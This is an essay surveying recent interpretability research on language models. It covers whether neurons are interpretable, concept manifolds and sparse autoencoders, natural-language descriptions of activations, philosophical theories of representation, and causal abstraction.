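Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including some he helped publish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published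 circuit of this kind. Another well-known example is a neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share.

The essay's evidence from retraining is more systematic. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broad categories, such as all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If the networks used superposition, we would expect unrelated things to share neurons in the smaller ones.

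Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases in language models to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which the range of inputs a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

Under this explanation, very different things can count as "one job" because a chain of small steps can connect them. Such a chain is easier to find after the fact than to predict. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did, is a partial safeguard. A better one would be to have someone judge which activations belong together without knowing how the neuron developed.

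Cammarata says the 90 percent figure also changes with how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He asks readers to treat the figure as a rough indication, and he included it partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

### Counting jobs by circuit

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

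The team first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so a neuron's weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain, contribute little to the model's predictions.

To count a neuron's functions, the team traced which earlier parts of the network drove its activation in different texts, and which later parts used its output. They then grouped texts with similar circuits and called each group a *mode*. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Comparing circuits is better than judging whether the texts look alike to a person, because texts with little in common can involve the same computation.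 But the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when tested against random text. In a harder test, the team ablated a neuron and put back the activations that its description predicted. At high activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that the team considered restorable. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

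Random text is an easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so the judge rarely has to decide whether the neuron would respond to Utah or to skiing. Precision would also be much lower on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages and the judge is right 95 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, precision is only 16 percent. The simulation test avoids this problem because it measures whether the predicted activations can serve the same function in the model as the neuron's real ones.

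### How many neurons are at work on a token

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. They let the loss rise by 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, instead of fixing the number of neurons. The table gives their results for models without mixture-of-experts layers.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
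|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out how a model processed one token.

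The original figure of 92.2 percent also excludes one expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent for the same loss, which is still considerably sparse. But as with SAE reconstructions, a small percentage increase in loss can hide a substantial drop in ability.

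The group also tested whether the router makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens in place of the router, so some of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

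Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used gradients to trace circuits of neurons. Tigges and colleagues also cite many earlier neuron studies. The new contribution in October was mainly Cammarata's account of why neurons had looked so messy.

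### Counting jobs by output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It raises the score of "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone would suggest two unrelated functions. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

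Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in the year. It estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce, by averaging the effect of small changes over many token positions. The readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions distort the average, and they developed a version that mostly discards those positions.

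With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

The table applies each study's criterion to the "John" neuron to show how much the count depends on the definition. The verdicts in the last column are guesses, except the third, which is Shone and Dunlap's.

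| Study | What counts as one job | Jobs of the "John" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Strong activations that share a theme, including related offshoots | One or two, depending on whether a shared name is a theme |
| Tigges and colleagues | Texts in which the neuron has similar causes and effects | Probably two, if different earlier neurons drive it |
| Shone and Dunlap | An output that adds no second, unrelated concept | One |

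The third criterion is the easiest to meet, because a neuron always adds the same vector or its negative. Meeting it doesn't make the neuron's concept abstract. The hacking tool and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron seems to represent a word. That may well be correct, but most people would hope to learn more from a claim that neurons are interpretable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers, a weakness they share with SAE features. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Unlike SAE features, neurons don't have to be trained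 separately.

### What readable neurons leave open

The strongest criticism of the return to neurons is that it may not get researchers far towards explaining complex behaviour. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

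The choice of test text also matters, because one of the original aims of interpretability was to predict what a model would do in situations nobody had tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore recommends testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The post also suggests a useful minimum standard: a reader should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. A description such as "Colorado" may not meet this standard.

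Even perfectly readable neurons would not explain the residual stream, which has no neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, so it needs compression more, and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while SAEs remain a reasonable tool for studying the residual stream.

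Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for instance because of the nonlinear representations described in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Whether neurons are polysemantic is therefore weaker evidence about superposition than either side of the dispute tends to assume.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Neurons and SAE features each describe a concept with a single number. This suits an amount, such as how much Arabic is in a text, better than a position in a cycle, such as the day of the week, which language models represent roughly as a ring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a curve or surface that represents a concept a *concept manifold*. They found similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The colours lay on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness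 as a second dimension.

To check that these shapes affect behaviour, the team gradually moved activations from the average position of one value to that of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way.

An SAE can cover a curve *globally*, with a few features that span the space containing the curve and vary in strength along it. It can instead *tile* the curve, with separate features for separate patches. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, centred at (2, 2), with Monday on the right-hand edge. Two features along the axes can reconstruct every day exactly, and so can seven features that each point at one day. The table compares the L1 penalties for three of the days, with $\lambda = 1$.

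| Day | Position on the plane | Penalty with two shared features | Penalty with one feature per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (3.00, 2.00) | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| Wednesday | (1.78, 2.97) | 4.75 | 3.47 |
| Saturday | (1.78, 1.03) | 2.80 | 2.05 |

The patches have the lower penalty for every day, and they need one active feature instead of two. But a list of seven features doesn't show that the week is a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday, whereas the two shared features preserve the ring. The giraffe is an extreme case, since each animal is a point in a fifty-dimensional space and the SAE marks each point separately.

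Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder would find the global solution if the reconstruction error is low, the dictionary contains a small group of directions that spans the right space, and no two directions overlap too much. For a curve in a plane, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. At most two directions in a plane can satisfy that, so a dictionary with a feature for every day breaks the condition.

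To find out what SAEs do in practice, the team first trained them on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Global coverage was best with about four active features. They then trained five designs of SAE on Llama, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each curve, they added features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving even when the group had many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

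Real SAEs therefore spread each curve over many partly overlapping features instead of using either of the two tidy solutions. Bhalla and colleagues call this *dilution*. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A label such as "1987" or "years ending in 7" could accurately describe such a feature without showing that it belongs to a timeline.

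Dilution could explain some earlier problems with SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve into different patches, so their features would differ even though both sets describe the curve well. Steering with one feature may also push the activations off the curve instead of along it, into a region the model does not normally use.

### Finding the features that belong together

If a concept is spread over many features, researchers need a way to find the group. Features that cover neighbouring patches need not point in similar directions, so comparing directions isn't enough. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together, using a model from physics called the Ising model. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination $s$ a probability $p(s)$ such that

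$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together for reasons the other features don't explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that share a curve globally should have positive couplings, while features for different days should have strongly negative ones, because a token rarely refers to two days at once. A strong coupling of either sign indicates that two features belong to the same group.

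On one of the Llama SAEs, this method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the team hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. But the team describes the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Their comparison with other ways of grouping features covered only three concepts, with three features for each.

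The data also can't yet establish that these shapes are manifolds. The team found most of them by varying one concept in a template and plotting the results, and they say the term is partly convention and partly hope. Curves don't rule out directions altogether, either. Hewitt points out that a linear method can still easily read the days of the week from a ring. But the curves do undermine the habit of giving each direction its own label.

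### Describing a whole activation in words

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in May 2026, do not require researchers to choose a unit. One language model describes an activation vector in text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. The description replaces an SAE's list of feature activations, and a good reconstruction indicates that it has preserved much of the information in the vector.

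A description can express things that a list of features expresses badly, such as who did what to whom, or that a date falls late on a Tuesday. It could mention a giraffe's height even if there were no feature for giraffes or height. It also doesn't require anyone to label thousands of features first.

But the description doesn't show which part of the activation represents what, so researchers don't have a direction to ablate or a neuron to trace. They could edit the text, rebuild the vector from it and put that vector into the model, but the edit might change many things at once.

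A description can contain false statements even if the activation can be reconstructed well from it. If the text mostly repeats what the prompt was about, the second model may guess the activation from that alone. A false statement about the model's plans could then remain because it does little harm to the reconstruction. Researchers could check for this by rebuilding the vector from a plain summary of the prompt, and by deleting individual statements to see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Testing whether the model *uses* the information would still require an intervention on the model itself.

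## What it takes to be a representation or an abstraction

Researchers who agree on which unit to study can still disagree about what it represents. Suppose an SAE feature is active on "Paris", on "the French capital" and on translations of both. Strengthening it makes the model write about Paris, and ablating it makes the model worse at answering questions about Paris. The feature might represent the city itself, the word "Paris" and its synonyms, or a pattern of word use, such as which words tend to appear near "Seine" and "Louvre".

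These answers differ on whether being active on "Paris Hilton" counts as a mistake, and the same problem arises for the direction that might represent plurals or just a final *s*. More experiments of the same kind won't settle which answer is right without a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

### Carrying information

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The Paris feature clearly carries information about words. Its link to the city is looser, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

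In a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two desert islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, convincingly. The octopus has no way of connecting the word "coconut" to coconuts, and Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

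*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) replies that earlier language use also connects people to much of what they talk about. Someone who has only read about Paris can still think about it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are even more optimistic, and take the success of probes as compelling evidence that a model's activations carry information about the world.

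An account of representation based on information alone cannot explain how a representation could be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. By the same reasoning, a feature that activates for both Paris the city and Paris Hilton would correctly represent "the city or the heiress".

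### Mirroring a structure

A second group of theories compares representations to maps, on which distances between dots are proportional to distances between towns. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. On this view, the Paris feature has its content only as part of a system. If the step from "France" to "Paris" in activation space is about the same as the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw", that step corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

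Correspondences between relations inside a system and relations outside it are easy to find. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. The system's later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success at some task must depend on how well that relation matches the outside one.

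Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to such relations. Merullo and others extracted the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" at certain layers and added it while the model processed other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", although the intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

Showing what the model's success depends on is harder, because word statistics also reflect facts about the world. A model could answer "Paris" from the geography of France or from the words that often appear near "France". Paris is a poor test case, since the capital is probably also the city that people mention most often with France. Australia and Nigeria are better, because texts may well link them more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real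 capitals or the word statistics more closely. If the model relies on the real capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second.

Chen and others have done part of this experiment. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But the team didn't test a rival structure based on word statistics. They also scored the models on whether their answers were true. Williams would instead score them on how probable their answers were, because both models had learned only to predict text.

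The clearest case of a representation is in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from games of Othello. Linear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. When the activations were changed to flip one piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It is less certain whether large language models represent real geography and use it in the same way.

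Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, thinks it is a mistake to require that a representation lead to successful behaviour. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman asks only that the representation support *robust* behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in the situation don't disrupt. This avoids deciding what a language model's task is, but it also gives up the best tool for deciding whether the model represents the city or the statistics, and Yetman's account is neutral on that question.

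### Function from training

Many philosophers explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to its function. Frogs snap at small black things, and natural selection preserved this habit because those things were usually flies. The brain state that triggers the snap therefore has the function of detecting flies, and it is in error when a bee or a pellet sets it off. These theories, known as *teleosemantics*, can treat the training of a neural network as another kind of selection.

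What a model's internal states have the function of representing depends on its training. In pre-training, the weights change only in response to the difference between the predicted and actual next token, so training reinforces a common falsehood as much as a common truth. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the right prediction of what people write. Fine-tuning on human ratings differs because raters reward answers partly for being true. Mollo and Millière argue that such fine-tuning can give internal states the function of representing the world. Millière and Buckner conclude that these representations depend on what training selected for, so a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

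A model's overall task doesn't determine what each of its parts represents. A model trained only to predict text might use an accurate list of capitals as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then choose a wrong one. The Paris feature could then represent the city even though the model was trained to predict text whether or not it is true.

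*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) challenges the optimistic conclusion from within teleosemantics. It argues that features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning makes them represent human *beliefs* about the world instead. This is plausible where raters judge from memory. If all of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney". But a rater who looks up the answer rewards "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the fact helps to explain why the model keeps giving that answer. Some training also checks answers automatically, for instance by running the model's code, so nobody's belief about the answer is directly involved.

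*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) makes a different proposal, which doesn't rely on training history. It argues that because AI systems are artifacts, their functions may come from the people who design, deploy and use them. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. Whatever its parts do to help it answer those questions is their function, whether or not anyone knows about it. The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. Forming these plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

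If the Paris feature helps a travel assistant by carrying information about the city, it represents the city. A linguist who used the same model only to study word frequencies might give the feature a different content, with no change inside the network. That is strange for a theory of what the network itself represents, but less so if we talk about representations to explain how well a system does the job people give it. According to the proposal, this explanation is what interpretability researchers usually want. Applying the proposal still requires something like the experiment with capitals, to find out whether the feature helps by tracking the city or by tracking words.

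Once researchers adopt a theory of content, they can test directly for misrepresentation. Suppose a model says that Paris Hilton was born in France. If the feature for the city of Paris is active and removing it corrects the answer, the feature probably misrepresented her as the city. Millière and Buckner describe a similar test for a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a probe to check whether the activations wrongly encode the subject as plural, then shift them to the singular to see whether the verb changes.

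### Three meanings of "abstraction"

People also call features abstractions, which can mean that a feature groups many instances into a category, stays active when the wording or language changes, or is a variable in a simpler model of the network's computation.

A feature can have one of these properties without the others. A feature for words that start with S groups thousands of words but doesn't respond consistently to their translations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds across languages, but it picks out one object, not a general category. In Bushnaq's imaginary drawing program, the "giraffe" feature could cover a general category and work across languages without being a variable, because the program computes with furriness and size. A variable also need not match any category a person would recognise. For example, it could be a counter that tracks repeated steps.

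### Causal abstraction with two variables

Causal abstraction is a precise version of the idea of a variable in a simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both.

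A simple model of the task takes four objects, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each coded as 0 or 1, and computes two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ is defined the same way for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

Now take a small neural network, adapted from theirs. Two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and their sum $p$ is 0 only if the first pair matches. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, with sum $q$. The rest of the network computes

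$$y = |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q),$$

and the answer is "yes" if $y$ is zero or negative. Nothing in this formula looks like "check whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$", but the network may still implement the simple model.

A researcher can test this with activation patching, running the network on a *base* input but replacing the first pair's activations with those from a *source* input. The matching swap in the simple model replaces the value of $B_1$ with its value on the source input. The network and the simple model should then give the same answer.

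| Run | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Simple model | $y$ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 0.01 | No |
| Source input: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0.01 | No |
| Base input with the first pair's neurons from the source | 0 | 0 | Yes | −1.98 | Yes |

Both original answers are "no", but the simple model predicts that the swap gives "yes", and the network does answer "yes". If the network's answer matches the simple model's prediction for every such swap, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" feature to change "Austin" to "Sacramento" is the same kind of experiment. Such experiments test much more than ablation does, because the simple model has to predict the new answer and not just a drop in performance.

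Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, no grouping of its neurons matched the variables, but they found a match after rotating a layer's activation space. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. If $\phi$ converts activations into the new coordinates, the researcher replaces some coordinates of $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ with those of $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$ and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The choice of coordinates matters because agreement under interventions does not by itself locate each variable in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

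If the network's parts match the variables well, Geiger and colleagues think the parts can inherit the variables' content. The neurons for the second pair represent "these two are the same" because they carry that information and the network uses it. Errors are harder to identify. If the network treats one mismatched pair as the same, it might be misrepresenting that pair, or it might be perfectly implementing a more complicated rule with one exception. Calling it a mistake means preferring the simpler model even though it fits the network slightly less well.

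### Can any network match any algorithm?

A flexible enough change of coordinates can produce variables that the network doesn't seem to have. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task that stores $B_1$ and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit stores $B_2$, whether the second pair matches, but $B_2$ is easy to work out from the two stored values because the second pair matches exactly when $B_1$ equals the answer (with 1 for "yes"). With $B_1$ and $B_2$ as the new coordinates, the circuit therefore implements the model that has both variables, though setting $B_1$ alone now means rewiring part of the circuit.

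Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any neural network matches any algorithm. Roughly, different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough $\phi$ can recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself. A perfect match therefore gives little information about the network when $\phi$ is unrestricted.

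They also tested this on the "Mary and John" task, where language models with random weights reached 100 percent agreement under swaps. So did the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. These are false positives of the kind called "dead salmon" for other interpretability methods. As training went on, however, a simpler $\phi$ was enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may tell us something about what the network has learned.

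The result revives an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to program states, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. The same problem arises for causal abstraction, even though it imposes this requirement.

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, for which the theorem doesn't hold. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the triviality, but point out that it assumes networks encode variables linearly. If some variables are encoded nonlinearly, researchers must either miss them or allow maps that can fit anything. Geiger and colleagues said in 2025 that no one had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pre-trained large language model. That makes the restriction reasonable for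 now, though some small networks clearly do encode variables nonlinearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If gender is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, then a singular man is $(-2, -1)$ and a singular woman is $(2, -1)$.

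Now we swap only the component along the diagonal between these two axes, which is proportional to the sum of the two coordinates. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman, so the swap raises the man's sum by 4, adding 2 to each coordinate. His vector becomes $(0, 1)$, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". It looks as if the model chooses verbs by gender, although the gender neuron has no effect. The swap used a direction that distinguishes men from women to move the activations along an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature, and found such features in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

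In the example with "man" and "woman", ordinary text exposes the mistake, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. It wouldn't expose a wrong account of addition that still gives the right sums. The problem may also affect SAE features, which use one direction to detect and another to write. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations ties the two directions together to some extent, but a feature that detects a concept and steers towards it could still combine two unrelated parts of the model.

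Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. They are willing to say that a network *implements* any algorithm that matches it, but not that every such match *explains* what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child who learned with shapes and faces really compares pairs, we would expect the child to cope with pairs of arrows too. Huang and others found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. An arbitrary map fitted to one set of inputs is unlikely to help with such predictions.

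This seems the best available reply, and it also applies to SAE features. But if we accept it, a high score on the inputs used to find a variable is no longer enough evidence, and researchers also have to test the variable on inputs that weren't used in the search.

### Real categories or useful groupings

Matching a simple model does not settle whether the model's categories are real. Realists about concepts think some categories, such as gold or tigers, exist independently of how anyone sorts things. Others think only individual examples and their similarities exist, and a category is a grouping someone makes for a purpose. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples, which is compatible with both views but fits the second more naturally.

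If realism is right, there is probably a correct list of features for SAEs to find. On this view, if one SAE has a single San Francisco feature and another has eleven, at most one of them has divided the examples correctly, and features that appear with one random seed but not another are probably mistakes. If categories are instead groupings, neither result is surprising, because the same examples can be grouped in many ways. But then "the model represents San Francisco" is shorthand for "this grouping is useful for describing the model", and anyone who makes the claim has to say what the grouping is useful for.

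This makes it easy to confuse realism about a network's variables with realism about categories in the world. Bushnaq's drawing program has a variable for furriness, which is not a fundamental category of nature, but none for giraffes, which are a clear example of a real category. One can therefore think that a network has definite variables, which researchers can identify correctly or incorrectly, without thinking that the world comes divided into concepts.

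Williams and colleagues question whether a network has only one correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one correct level. Similarly, a broad San Francisco feature and eleven narrower ones might each be useful for different purposes. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that there is one correct division.

The comparison with biology works less well for features that change with the random seed. Organs consist of cells, but a feature from one training run may have no recognisable relation to anything in the next. If both runs cover the same curve or plane with different features, they may still describe the same thing in two ways. Otherwise, at least one of them has probably learned something that isn't in the model. Absorption is also hard to defend as a level of description, because "female words except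 Lily" isn't a useful category at any level.

### Are features the parts of meaning?

SAEs might also seem to bear on an old dispute about word meaning. According to *holism*, words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Word embeddings fit this view well, since a word's position is informative mainly because of the words near it. SAE features suggest another view, in which the meaning of "king" consists of parts such as "male", "royal" and "leader".

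Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues against this second picture on the grounds that features can add up to a word's activation vector without being parts of the word's meaning. If every English word were printed on a sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, the same strip could help to rebuild many different words, but we would learn nothing from it about what those words mean.

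Features also don't look much like parts of meaning. In the one-layer model from *Towards Monosemanticity*, only four features contribute noticeably to the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. The first captures most of the word's meaning, so the features hardly break that meaning down. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries, which are too specific to be building blocks for other meanings. Features look even less like parts of meaning because of absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead.

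The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older puzzle. If "coloured" is part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave another possible meaning, but it is hard to say what that meaning would be. Features come in degrees, so one can also ask what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

Grindrod concludes that features don't refute holism, because they can be added to the same network of similarities as words, as further items with their own meanings. The argument requires features to be countable. Between any two directions there is always another, so if every direction were a feature, there would be no separate items to connect. Grindrod thinks it unlikely that every direction is a feature, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

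Colours and dates are harder cases. There is another shade halfway between any two shades, and Llama seems to represent colours on a continuous surface. A holist could define similarity as distance, which exists between any two points in a continuous space. But Grindrod's version of holism relies on each word's nearest neighbours, and a point on a continuous surface has none. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, so meanings are probably a mixture of separate items and smooth regions.

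The evidence against parts of meaning is also limited by the quality of the SAEs. As with the giraffe, SAEs may miss general attributes that a model does use. A method that recovered those attributes would make the second picture much more plausible.

### Do features show understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a more positive conclusion from features. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them.

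They use features as evidence for the first level. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which connects many different ways of presenting the bridge. They accept that this isn't enough, because any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal states that correlate with what the text is about. They therefore also require the feature to play a causal role, and cite the steering experiment in which Claude identified itself as the bridge. They also take Claude's false statement to suggest that the concept has correct and incorrect uses.

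The steering evidence is too weak to support this argument, because steering at such an extreme strength doesn't show that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the model misused the concept when it made the false statement, since researchers forced the feature to be active.

Another worry is that the SAE, rather than the model, groups different inputs together, as the "giraffe" feature groups many descriptions of giraffes in a program with no single state for them. But an SAE feature is only a weighted sum with a threshold, or something nearly as simple, so it couldn't respond to both a Japanese sentence about a bridge and a photograph of that bridge unless the model had already given them something in common. This part of the argument seems sound, even if what they share consists of several variables.

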